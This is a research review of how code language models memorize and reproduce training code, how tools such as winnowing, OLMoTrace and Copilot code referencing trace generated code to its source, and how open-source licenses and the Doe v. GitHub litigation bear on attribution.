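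Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that deduplicating the training data only slightly reduced how much text the Pythia language models reproduced. The largest models reproduced 72.8 percent of the English passages tested when trained on the original data and 71.8 percent when trained on deduplicated data. The models trained on deduplicated data went through their smaller corpus one and a half times, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The researchers also suggest that deduplication removed whole files but left passages such as license notices that recur in otherwise different files. BigCode also compared whole files when it deduplicated The Stack v2, so that corpus could still contain many copies of a function that people had pasted into different programs.

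Much less is known about code that exists in only a few copies. The extraction test on CodeGen used passages with at least five copies. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), which studied Java, sampled pre-training code that was duplicated more than three times, and it lists the lack of low-duplication data as a limitation.

### Which kinds of snippets models memorize

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by supplying new data. They collected Python code from 25 popular GitHub repositories created after the release of the newest model they tested. They then trained six existing models on this code for six passes and tried to extract 3,000 snippets of 100 tokens, using the first half of each as a prompt. They generated five outputs per prompt and excluded any snippet that the model could already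 produce before the extra training.

All six models memorized license text far more than anything else. Only about 21 of the snippets (0.7 percent) were license text, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the finding is plausible because license notices repeat from file to file. In the CodeGen experiment, lists and tables of data were easier to extract than program logic. The largest model reproduced 93 of 135 data passages (69 percent), 296 of 679 passages of ordinary code (44 percent), and 7 of 13 license passages.

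Frequent snippets were more likely to be memorized in Catal's experiment, with odds ratios of 3.17 and 8.91 in two versions of the analysis. Simple snippets, which compress well, were also more likely to be memorized. The paper ranks control flow, such as loops and if-statements, as the second most memorized kind of code, at 25.2 percent. But it gives the same figure for control flow's share of the code snippets, so 25.2 percent probably isn't a memorization rate.

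### Whether models state the right license

In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know which code is under the GPL, which is a different ability from reciting the license. They first needed a rule for deciding when a model must have copied a function, so they had WizardCoder, whose training data is public, complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that it had never seen. The model sometimes matched simple unseen functions perfectly, so similar text was not enough to show copying. They settled on four conditions: the original has more than ten lines, its cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through the code) is above 3, the texts are at least moderately similar, and the two versions share at least one identical comment.

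WizardCoder's output met this rule for 24 functions, all from its training data. In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 more functions met it, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average ruled out independent creation for 32. The rule is strict, so it misses much of the copying, but the output it flags is very likely copied.

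The benchmark consists of 4,187 functions from widely copied Python files that state their license at the top. Fourteen models completed the functions, and whenever an output met the rule, the researchers asked the model for the license. The models copied between 0 and 2.17 percent of the functions. Some of the results were:

| Model | Functions copied | Correct license |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 | 73% |
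| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0% |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 27 | 4% |

The better scores are less impressive than they look because Apache 2.0 covers 84 percent of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark. If the copied functions had a similar mix, a model that always answered "Apache" would have scored about as well on permissive code as GPT-4o, which got 85 percent right.

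The fourteen models together copied 25 functions under copyleft licenses, where that guess would fail, and named the right license for only two of them. Both correct answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 25 cases are too few to rank the models. Xu and colleagues speculate that some companies filter out statements that would reveal copyleft sources, though they have no direct evidence for this. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

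Even a correct answer in this test would not satisfy most licenses, because the benchmark scores only the license, not the copyright notice. Models also do poorly at pointing to the source. According to *CodeGenLink* (2025), an earlier study by the same team found that models could provide several links for the code they generated, but few were likely to be its true origin.

### Training methods that reduce memorization

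Catal and his coauthors ran their experiment mainly to test differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any single training example. At each step, the training software computes the adjustment that each snippet would make to the weights, shrinks any adjustment larger than a fixed size, averages them and adds random noise. Adding or removing one snippet can then change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

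The weakest setting was ε = 10, for which this factor is about 22,000. That is almost worthless as a mathematical guarantee, but in practice memorization fell by about 70 percent for license text, almost 100 percent for import statements, and about 20 percent for control flow. The stronger settings, 1 and 0.1, brought little further improvement. The models' scores on programming tests did not change significantly, but the models had learned to program in their original training, which involved no added noise. The experiment therefore can't show how differential privacy would affect a code model trained with it from the beginning.

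If these results carried over to a full training run, a model would lose most of the license text it had memorized but keep most of the logic, which would make attribution harder. The mathematical guarantee is also weakest for widely copied code because it covers one snippet at a time. For a function that appears in a hundred snippets, the exponent in the bound is a hundred times as large.

Developers can also reduce recitation after a model has memorized text. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer another model's paraphrases of passages it could recite over the original passages. This cut the share of book passages that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced from 15.6 to 1.6 percent, but its ability to quote famous texts on request also fell, from 26.5 to 1.5 percent. A variant that trains the model to obey an instruction about copying avoided most of this loss. Ordinary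 instruction tuning, which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant, also reduced recitation considerably.

Chen and colleagues tested prose and poetry, not code. Meeus and colleagues tried related methods on code and found that all of them reduced the model's programming ability somewhat. Training the model to prefer rewritten functions that do the same thing gave the best balance. This could make provenance harder to trace, since a rewritten function has the same source as a verbatim copy but is less likely to match that source in a text search. A license notice is also one of the few things that a code model ought to reproduce word for word.

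### Whether old code is more at risk

Old, widely copied code seems both more likely to be memorized and harder to credit, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly by comparing memorization rates for code of different ages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* comes closest, but it compares code written before a model's training cutoff with code written after it, so a function from 1990 and one from 2024 would be in the same group.

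The experiments support the inference only for old code that has been copied widely. A model may well have memorized a compression routine that hundreds of projects have pasted into their own files, but probably not a small utility that someone uploaded once in 2012. Models may not recite even widely copied code. Half of the functions in the LiCoEval benchmark came from files that at least 54 projects had reused, yet no model recited more than about 2 percent of the benchmark by the study's strict rule.

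Comparing programming languages doesn't settle whether models memorize older code more. OLMo-3-32B functionally memorized 3.4 percent of the C functions and the same share of the Rust functions, twice the rate for Java and Go. C dates from the early 1970s, while Rust had its first stable release in 2015. Most of the other experiments used only Python, so they included little or no code from before the 1990s.

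The evidence that old code is harder to credit is stronger, though also indirect. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that The Stack v2 usually recorded the wrong project for files that exist in several projects, and tracing such copies requires version histories that much old code lacks. If a function's code is the same in a thousand copies but the notices above it differ, a model could also learn the function well without learning whom to credit. Xu and colleagues excluded functions with two licenses or marked as copied from elsewhere, so LiCoEval can't show how often this happens, and the poor results they reported come from code whose license was unusually clear.

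Researchers could test the effect of code's age directly on a model whose training data is public. They could group functions by age, match the groups on language, length and number of copies, and measure how much of each group the model reproduces. They would need a more reliable date than the earliest commit, because old code uploaded late would be grouped with newer code, making any difference look smaller than it is.

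## Tests of tools that match generated code to its source

The memorization experiments started with a known training file and checked whether a model could reproduce it. A programmer who has just accepted a coding assistant's suggestion has the code but doesn't know its source, which, if it exists, could be any of several billion files. Tools that search for the source mostly use fingerprints, exact-span search or vector search.

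### Fingerprints

*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) introduced the method of that name, which chooses a few hashes, called fingerprints, to represent a document. One of the three had been running MOSS, an online service for finding copied programming assignments, since 1997, and MOSS adopted a version of the method.

The software first removes details that shouldn't affect the comparison, such as spaces. Take the line of the Quake III function that contains the constant:

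`i = 0x5f3759df - ( i >> 1 );`

Without spaces it has 20 characters. The software hashes every overlapping run of k characters, and with k = 5 there are 16 such runs. Real tools use better hash functions, but a simple one is enough to work through by hand: multiply the ASCII codes of the five characters by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and add the results. This gives:

```
i=0x5  1116    =0x5f  1239    0x5f3  1110    x5f37  1011
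5f375   895    f3759   866    3759d  1048    759df  1242
59df-  1100    9df-(   943    df-(i  1124    f-(i>  1042
-(i>>   998    (i>>1   929    i>>1)   816    >>1);   792
```

A window of w = 4 hashes then slides along the list one step at a time, and the software keeps the smallest hash in each window. The first window contains 1116, 1239, 1110 and 1011, so it keeps 1011. The second drops 1116 and adds 895, which is now the smallest. The next four windows all give 866. The line ends up with seven fingerprints: 1011, 895, 866, 943, 929, 816 and 792.

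Winnowing catches every shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters, which is eight here. Any eight characters contain four runs of five, which fill one window. The eight digits of the constant, 5f3759df, produce the second row above. Any other program with those digits has a window with the same four hashes, so winnowing also keeps 866 for that program, whatever code surrounds the constant. Winnowing can miss shorter runs. For example, it keeps none of the three hashes from the seven characters `i=0x5f3` in the line.

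A larger window leaves fewer fingerprints to store but raises the minimum length at which a match is guaranteed to be detected. On random text, winnowing with a window of w hashes keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes. An older method, which keeps every hash divisible by some number p, is simpler but can miss a match however long it is. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages with p = 50, one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters had no fingerprint.

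To search a collection, a tool looks up the query's fingerprints in an index and ranks documents by how many fingerprints they share with the query. Renaming a variable affects only the fingerprints near it. For example, changing `i` to `bits` leaves five of the line's seven fingerprints unchanged. MOSS's developers found that they could also replace every variable name with the same symbol before hashing, as long as they made k slightly larger.

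Some of this cleaning discards evidence of provenance. Schleimer and colleagues list copyright notices among the boilerplate that many users want to ignore. The version of winnowing that Gurioli and colleagues tested in 2026 removes comments, which were the best evidence in the Quake III case.

### Exact-span search

OLMoTrace looks for passages of a model's output that occur word for word in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The training data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

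The search relies on a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some token to the end, and a suffix array lists all of a text's suffixes in alphabetical order. For the five tokens `x = x * y`, the order is:

```
* y
= x * y
x * y
x = x * y
y
```

Suppose a model outputs `x * z`, which would fall between the third and fourth entries in the list. Because the list is sorted, one of these two neighbors must be the suffix that shares the longest beginning with the output. The third entry shares two tokens and the fourth shares one, so the longest match is `x *`. Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so searching 4.6 trillion suffixes takes only about 42 steps.

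OLMoTrace repeats this search from every token of the output and discards any span that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the spans with the rarest combinations of tokens, at most one for every 20 tokens of output. For each span, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by how well they fit the whole prompt and response. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds per response.

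Some of these choices suit prose better than code. A span cannot continue past a period or a line break, so a ten-line function can match only in pieces of one line or less, and an expression such as `self.items.append` usually breaks at each dot. Choosing ten documents at random may also leave out the original when the code has many copies.

### Vector search

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar vectors. Gurioli and colleagues trained SourceTracker, a network that turns a piece of code into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on batches of 2,048 pairs, each a 60-token fragment and the complete snippet it was cut from. Training pulled the vectors of each pair together and pushed the vectors of different snippets apart. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a||b|),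 which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Comparing a query with every vector in a large corpus would be slow, so the database links each vector to some of its neighbors. The links are arranged in layers, with a few widely spaced vectors in the top layer and all the vectors in the bottom one. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to the neighbor closest to the query, and goes down a layer when no neighbor is closer. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors, but the search can miss the nearest one.

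Vector search can find a source even if a model has changed many of the names, but it lacks winnowing's guarantee and doesn't identify which passage matched. Gurioli and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in HybridSourceTracker, which uses vector search to pick 100 candidates and winnowing to rank them.

### The HybridSourceTracker experiment

Gurioli and colleagues drew 10 million snippets at random from The Stack v2 and set aside a tenth of them for testing. They cut fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from test snippets and measured how highly each method ranked the right snippet among as many as 100,000. To imitate a model that adapts code to a user's project, they renamed words in half of the fragments. In those fragments, each word of more than three characters that occurred more than twice had a 20 percent chance of being replaced throughout by eight random letters and digits.

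They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rankᵢ

Here |Q| is the number of queries and rankᵢ is the position of the right snippet in the results for query i. A query whose results don't include the right snippet scores 0. If three queries put it first, second and nowhere, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50 percent. With 100,000 snippets to search, the results were:

| Method | 7 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens |
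|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 26.1% | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| Winnowing | 20.4% | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| SourceTracker alone | 5.5% | 53.8% | 81.2% |
| HybridSourceTracker | 10.5% | 68.9% | 89.6% |

No method did well with seven tokens, or about a line and a half of code. At 30 tokens, the hybrid and winnowing were practically tied. The hybrid led by 5.4 points at 60 tokens, or about six and a half lines, but by only 1.5 points at 480 tokens. Speed is a stronger argument for the hybrid, because winnowing's search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection.

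The winnowing baseline could probably have done better. To save time, it ignored any fingerprint found in more than 0.5 percent of the snippets and looked up at most 64 hashes per query, so the guarantee about eight shared characters no longer held. It also kept only 16 bits of each hash, which allows 65,536 fingerprints, so unrelated passages would often have shared one. Gurioli and colleagues don't mention replacing variable names with a single symbol, as the makers of MOSS did.

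Renaming hurts OLMoTrace because an exact span ends wherever the output and the source differ. In the Quake III line, changing `i` to `bits` leaves only `= 0x5f3759df - (` and `>> 1);`, and the second piece could come from many programs. Longer fragments usually contain more names, so renaming cuts them into more pieces, many of them too common to identify the source. Winnowing counts shared fingerprints wherever they occur and loses only the few around each change. OLMoTrace did best on 7-token fragments, in which a word seldom appears three times, the minimum for it to be renamed.

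But renaming probably doesn't explain the whole gap at 60 tokens. A fragment with two eligible words would come out of the renaming procedure unchanged 64 percent of the time, so many of the "renamed" fragments must have been exact copies, which a search for exact text should find. OLMoTrace's rule about line breaks and its limit on spans may have caused some of the failures. Its standard settings keep only three spans from a 60-token query and retrieve at most ten documents for each. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because every fragment in the OLMoTrace test went through the renaming procedure, compared with half of the fragments for the other methods.

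### From the test to real output

Gurioli and colleagues cut the queries in this experiment from known files instead of generating them with a model, so each query had a right answer. A model may also add, remove or reorder statements, or combine several sources. The researchers left out such cases because there would often be no single source to find. Meeus and colleagues found that models can reproduce a function's behavior with quite different code, and a search for similar text would miss most of those functions too.

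The tests also searched far fewer snippets than a real training corpus contains. Scores generally fell as the collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 snippets, and billions of files would contain far more near-copies that a tool could mistake for the source. Gurioli and colleagues expect a vector search of 100 billion snippets to take milliseconds, but they extrapolated this from query times on smaller collections.

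They suggest that many of the wrong answers would still be useful, because a language model judged them similar to the query. But on a scale from 1 (independent) to 5 (clearly derived), wrong answers to 60-token queries averaged only 2.2, while the true sources averaged 4.5. A user who looked at the top result could therefore often tell that it was wrong, but would still have no source.

### Matching in coding assistants

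GitHub Copilot has had a duplicate filter since June 2022. It lets users block suggestions of 150 or more characters, not counting spaces, that match public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). In the same announcement, GitHub promised a list of matching code that users could sort by license or commit date. The feature that followed, code referencing, is for people who allow matching suggestions. When they accept one, Copilot logs the address of each matching file and its license, if GitHub found one. The log entries shown in the documentation don't include a date for the matching code, so a user can't see which copy is the oldest.

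Copilot compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. According to GitHub, the compared text is about 150 characters long. GitHub refreshes the index every few months. The search does not cover code hosted elsewhere or suggestions the user has edited. Typically, less than 1 percent of suggestions match code in the index.

With its 150-character threshold, Copilot's filter can miss a short but distinctive function. The InvSqrt version of the Quake III function has only about 120 characters without spaces and comments, so Copilot could reproduce all of it without triggering the filter, unless neighboring code also matched.

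The index also differs from Copilot's training data. It may include code published after the model's training ended, which can't be the source of the output, and it may lack training code whose repository has since disappeared.

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent, which works on programming tasks in the background, doesn't support Block mode. Instead, the agent highlights matching code in its session log and links to the original. A company that has chosen to block matches can therefore still receive matching code, and its developers may not notice unless they open the log.

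Amazon's tools come closer than GitHub's to searching the training data. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the reference tracker in the company's earlier coding assistant, CodeWhisperer, was designed to flag suggestions that resembled open-source training data. Such a match is better evidence that the model saw the code than a match in GitHub's index. CodeWhisperer's successor, Amazon Q Developer, keeps a log that can show the license, source and matching fragment. AWS's *Using code references* gives no minimum length for a match.

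Code references are on by default in most editors that support Q Developer, but Amazon is replacing Q Developer with another assistant, Kiro. AWS closed Q Developer to new users on 15 May 2026 and will end support for its editor plugins on 30 April 2027. In Kiro, code references are off by default, according to Kiro's *Code references*. The setting is labeled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code when the setting is off, but the documentation doesn't state this directly.

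### Snippet scanners

Companies can also scan finished code, whether a person or a model wrote it. Most license-checking tools look only at a project's declared dependencies, according to the OpenChain Project's *AI-Generated Code* (2026). Snippet scanners compare parts of the source text, so they can find code that someone pasted in or a model generated. OpenChain's own compliance standard does not require snippet scanning.

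Black Duck, a commercial scanner, computes hashes over a sliding window and sends a sample of them to the company's database for comparison. Synopsys, which then owned Black Duck, said in 2024 that the database covered more than 6 million open-source projects. Black Duck's *About snippet matching* says that five to seven lines of average code can typically produce a match. One dense line is sometimes enough, but a match may take more than 20 very short lines. The scanner proposes a source, shows alternatives, and adds the source to the project's list of components only after the user confirms it.

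When several components match, Black Duck picks the one that ranks highest in its database. It breaks ties by highest license risk, and any remaining ties by earliest release. This order makes sense for a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but it is a poor way to find the original author.

A scanner from the software company JFrog compares whole functions with a catalog of public code and reports the repository, license and known security flaws of each match, according to JFrog's *Snippet Detection*.

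Snippet scans take a lot of work to review. AboutCode's *Importance of snippet matching for software provenance analysis* reports that a prominent commercial tool returned at least ten false matches for every true one, and that hundreds of audits found very few snippets that were both copied and unattributed. It recommends identifying whole packages and files first and scanning only what remains. AboutCode makes ScanCode, an alternative to such tools, so it isn't neutral, and its findings about code that people copied may not apply to generated code. But the causes of false matches it describes apply to any scanner. For example, two programmers may have used the same code generator, or there may be only one way to call a particular library.

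AboutCode has since started ai-gen-code-search, a project for generated code. Its developers argue that exact matching works badly on such code because a model given the same prompt twice may write slightly different code. Their tool uses locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike ordinary hashing, tends to give similar fragments similar hashes.

### Which copy a search finds

All of these tools return a copy of the code, but for an old program that copy is often not the original. If a stranger uploaded a 1990 Usenet program to GitHub with an MIT license, Copilot's log could contain the correct match and license, and a user who relied on it would credit the stranger. A longer match would make the mistake more convincing. A better matching method would not find the Usenet posting, because it is not in GitHub's index.

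When the index contains several copies of the same code, their licenses may conflict. In an example in GitHub's documentation, a solution to the programming exercise FizzBuzz matches two files, one under the GPL and one with no license that GitHub could identify. The user has to decide which file's terms to follow without knowing which file came first or whether either author copied the code.

Gurioli and colleagues propose using the SWHIDs in The Stack v2 to trace a matching file to its repository, commits and authors, which they write would take no additional data collection. That may be true for a program that began on GitHub, but for copied files the corpus often records a repository other than the earliest one. A search limited to the deduplicated corpus also can't return the copies that BigCode removed, even if one of them had the original notice. For legacy code, it would be more useful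 to list every known copy with its date and notice, so that the user could at least see where they differ.

### Similarity and influence

A match with the right file still doesn't prove that the model learned the code from it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output. The length of a match is only a rough guide to how strong the evidence is. GitHub recommends FizzBuzz for checking that code referencing works, because Copilot will typically suggest a common solution that many people have published. Even a 150-character match with FizzBuzz is therefore weak evidence of where a suggestion came from, whereas a match with the eight digits of the Quake III constant is strong evidence of a common ancestor. OLMoTrace partly accounts for this by selecting spans for rarity rather than length, which Liu and colleagues found also led to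 more relevant documents.

Influence-based methods address causation more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if a training example had counted for more or less in training. The classical version, the influence function, estimates the effect of a training example z on the model's loss for an output x:

influence(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each model parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative result means that giving z more weight would have made x more likely. Two files with similar text can therefore have different influence, and a file can influence an output that doesn't resemble it.

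The calculation takes a lot of computing power because H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers use approximations, but Liu and colleagues still consider influence functions impractical for trillions of training tokens. They use matching text instead, assuming that similar examples are likely to be influential.

*TRAK* (2023) presents a method that needs less computation and tests it on facts instead of code. The researchers trained a language model further on a set of abstracts and selected questions that it could answer only after this training. They then tested whether the method could identify the abstracts that had made each answer possible. Nobody outside the company that owns a commercial code model can run such a test on it, because the calculation needs both the weights and the training data.

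Text search can fail even when the model was trained on the source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models questions about the articles. The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answers. Averaged over the models and several prompt styles, the best ordinary search method put a correct source in its top ten 37.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.2 percent for a ranking model trained to reject the decoys. Most of the prompts were disguised and the articles were prose, so the rates for code could be quite different.

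Influence-based methods also have difficulty with code that has many copies. As in the tests of counterfactual memorization, no single copy makes much difference, so each may get a very low score even though the model learned the function from them together. A high score would at most identify an influential training file, and that file could still have the wrong author's name at the top.

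## License duties and what courts have decided

Even when a model's output can be traced to its source, whether anyone owes the author credit depends on the license and on whether copyright law required permission for the copying. American and European courts have begun to rule on the second point, mostly in cases about books, songs and legal summaries.

### What the licenses require

An open-source license permits copying on certain conditions. The main ones are:

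| License | Copies of the source code | Modified versions | Compiled programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright notice and license text | Same | Same |
| BSD (three-clause) | Keep the copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer | Same | Reproduce them in the documentation or other materials |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the license and keep all notices | Also mark the changed files | Include the license and any credits from the project's NOTICE file |
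| GPL, version 2 | Keep all notices and include the license | Also mark and date the changes, and put the whole work under the GPL | Also supply the source code or offer it in writing |

The MIT license requires the notice and the permission text to be "included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software", but it doesn't define a substantial portion. Someone who pastes ten lines from a 5,000-line library could argue that they don't have to include the notice. BSD has no such threshold, but copyright law sets one for every license. Nobody needs permission to copy a fragment that is too short or too ordinary to protect, so the license conditions don't apply to it.

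All four licenses depend on the original notice reaching the person who copies the code. If a coding assistant suggests MIT code without its notice, the user can't comply even with that license's one-sentence condition. The user risks more with GPL code, because a company that distributes a program containing it may have to release the whole program's source code.

The GPL's duties mostly begin when someone passes the code on. Version 3, from 2007, lets people make and run copies "without conditions" if they don't share them. A company that copies a GPLv3 program onto its own servers for training may be complying with the license, and the argument is about what it later releases. Unlicensed files come with no such permission, so a company that trains on them needs a legal exception.

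### Training, output and the license

The objecting programmers base their case on the terms they offered, which were free code in return for credit and, under the GPL, shared improvements. In *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025), the programmers suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI accused the companies of intentionally removing author and license information from their code, then knowingly distributing copies without it. They don't accept that small changes make a copy something new. The Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024) records their allegation that Copilot's output is often a verbatim copy, and even more often a near-identical one with insignificant variations.

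Developers of models reply that a model learns statistical patterns and that most of its output isn't a copy of any particular program, so a license for copies and derivative works doesn't cover that output. They also argue that training is fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission. If so, they don't need the license, and its conditions don't bind them. GitHub can also point to its terms of service, which let it copy and analyze whatever users upload. That argument is weak for an old program uploaded by someone who didn't hold the rights to it, because the uploader could not give GitHub rights that belonged to someone else.

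Several public-interest groups sided with the companies for their own reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed what it saw as an attempt to create a new right of attribution (EFF, 2025). US law gives programmers no general right to be credited. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, argued that the law on removing author information covers exact copies and large excerpts, but not new adaptations. That position would still allow a claim over a long passage that a model reproduced word for word.

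Each side has the better argument for some model output. No license could reasonably apply to a routine loop that thousands of programmers have written, but the Quake III function reproduced with its original comments is a copy by any ordinary standard. Experiments suggest that most output is closer to the routine loop, though some recent models reproduce far more of their training code than others.

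### Jacobsen v. Katzer

The legal consequence of leaving out a notice that a license requires depends on whether including it is only a promise or a condition of the permission to copy. If it is only a promise, leaving the notice out breaks a contract, and the author can claim any money lost as a result, which for free software may be nothing. If it is a condition, copying without the notice is copyright infringement, and a court can order the copier to stop.

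The leading US decision on these duties concerns JMRI, open-source software that controls model railroads from a computer. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the project's files in a commercial program but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes, all of which the project's Artistic License required. Robert Jacobsen, who managed the project, sought an injunction. A district judge refused it, reasoning that the license was so broad that Katzer could at most have broken a contract.

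In August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed with the district court. The license allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and under California contract law those words normally create a condition. The court also said that authors who charge nothing can still have an economic interest to protect, because credit can bring a project users and reputation, and a record of changes helps its developers improve the software. The case went back to the district court and settled in 2010, when Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

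The reasoning applies well to the common licenses. BSD, Apache and version 2 of the GPL all use "provided that", and the MIT license grants its permission "subject to the following conditions". But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Distributing code without its notice should meet that test, but using a developer's name to advertise a product, which the BSD license also forbids, probably would not.

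Katzer had plainly copied the files, so the Federal Circuit did not need to decide what counts as a copy. A court considering a language model would have to decide that first.

### Doe v. GitHub: the complaint and the dismissals

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of people with code on GitHub. They alleged that the companies had broken open-source licenses and GitHub's own terms, but their main claim was under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1202 protects copyright management information, which includes authors' names, copyright notices and license terms. It forbids people to intentionally remove that information, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it, if they know or should know that this will help or hide infringement.

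EFF pointed out that the programmers did not claim Copilot's output infringed their copyright. This is likely because American authors must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source programmers do. Courts have generally not required registration for claims under section 1202, which also provides for damages of at least $2,500 per violation. In their complaint, the programmers estimated minimum damages of $9 billion, assuming that each of 1.2 million users had received one offending output and counting three violations per output.

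One offending output per user is plausible, given how often Copilot recited code in GitHub's own 2021 trial, but the estimate depended much more on the legal claim that each such output was a violation.

One example in the complaint showed OpenAI's Codex completing a function called isEven with code from Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, including a placeholder from one of the book's exercises. This was good evidence of copying, but Haverbeke was not a plaintiff. In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar ruled that the plaintiffs could not seek damages without an example of their own code being copied, though they could seek an order against future copying. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, he also dismissed claims including fraud, false designation of origin and interference with contracts.

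The programmers then presented outputs that closely matched code some of them had written. In January 2024, Tigar ruled that three of them could seek damages, but he permanently dismissed several state-law claims because they amounted to copyright claims under other names. He also dismissed the claims about removed information, because the programmers' examples differed slightly from their code. Sookman (2024) explains in *Generative AI litigation* that Tigar accepted the companies' argument that section 1202 applies only to identical copies.

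Tigar gave the programmers another chance to amend, and they cited a study of memorization to argue that identical copies were likely. In June 2024 he dismissed the claim for good, noting that the same study had found Copilot rarely produced memorized code in ordinary use. He then let the programmers appeal immediately on one question. According to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that follows the appeal, the question is whether the two relevant parts of section 1202(b) impose an "identicality" requirement.

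An identicality rule would let almost any copier escape section 1202 by making a few changes. Someone who deleted the author's name and renamed one variable would escape, while someone who only deleted the name would not. The rule also suits old code poorly, because even faithful copies of an old file are often not identical. But without a limit like this, the section could reach anyone who writes something similar to an earlier work and doesn't mention its author. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in February 2026, Judge Eric Miller was concerned about where the statute draws the line. Jesse Panuccio, representing the programmers, answered that courts had been drawing such lines about copying for 250 years.

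### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) on 16 September 2026. It first held that the programmers had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution.

The plaintiffs lost on the main question. By their own account, Copilot identifies statistical patterns in billions of lines of code and produces the most likely continuation of a prompt. Miller therefore concluded that Copilot and Codex don't remove information from an existing copy, but "create new works that never contained that information". The complaint called some outputs "essentially verbatim", but alleging that similar code lacked a notice was not enough without facts showing that someone had removed or altered the notice.

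The decision depends more on how the code was produced than on its text. A developer who downloads a GPL file, deletes the author's header and publishes the rest has removed copyright management information. If Copilot generates the same lines one token at a time, nobody has deleted a header from that output, although the author is equally uncredited. The Ninth Circuit's reading follows the words "remove or alter" quite closely, and it makes section 1202 of little use to authors whose code a model reproduces.

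Supporters of the ruling differ somewhat in how broadly they describe it. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, presented it as a big win for internet users and programmers. CCIA, an industry association that had filed a brief for the companies, said in the headline of *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the court "saves AI training". But the court ruled on section 1202, not on whether training is fair use, and CCIA itself warns that the decision is no blanket defense. Generated code can still infringe copyright, and a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

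The programmers also had what the court called an "input" theory, that the companies removed notices while preparing the training data. The panel refused to consider it because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains, the programmers had not sufficiently notified the court that they wanted to pursue it. They therefore forfeited the argument, and no court decided whether it was right.

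That theory fits the statute better than the one that failed, because a file in a corpus starts as an exact copy and some developers do delete text from it. BigCode, for example, redacted names in The Stack v2. But it did so to protect privacy, and a plaintiff would have to show that a developer knew, or had reason to know, that removing the information would help or conceal infringement.

The lawsuit continues on two contract claims from the original complaint. These claims matter because the companies could have broken a license that requires a notice even if no notice was "removed" from Copilot's output. The programmers must still show that the companies were bound by the licenses and did something the licenses cover. A request for the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal is normally due within 14 days, and press coverage up to early December mentions no such request. A petition to the Supreme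 Court is due by 15 December 2026 unless the Court extends the deadline.

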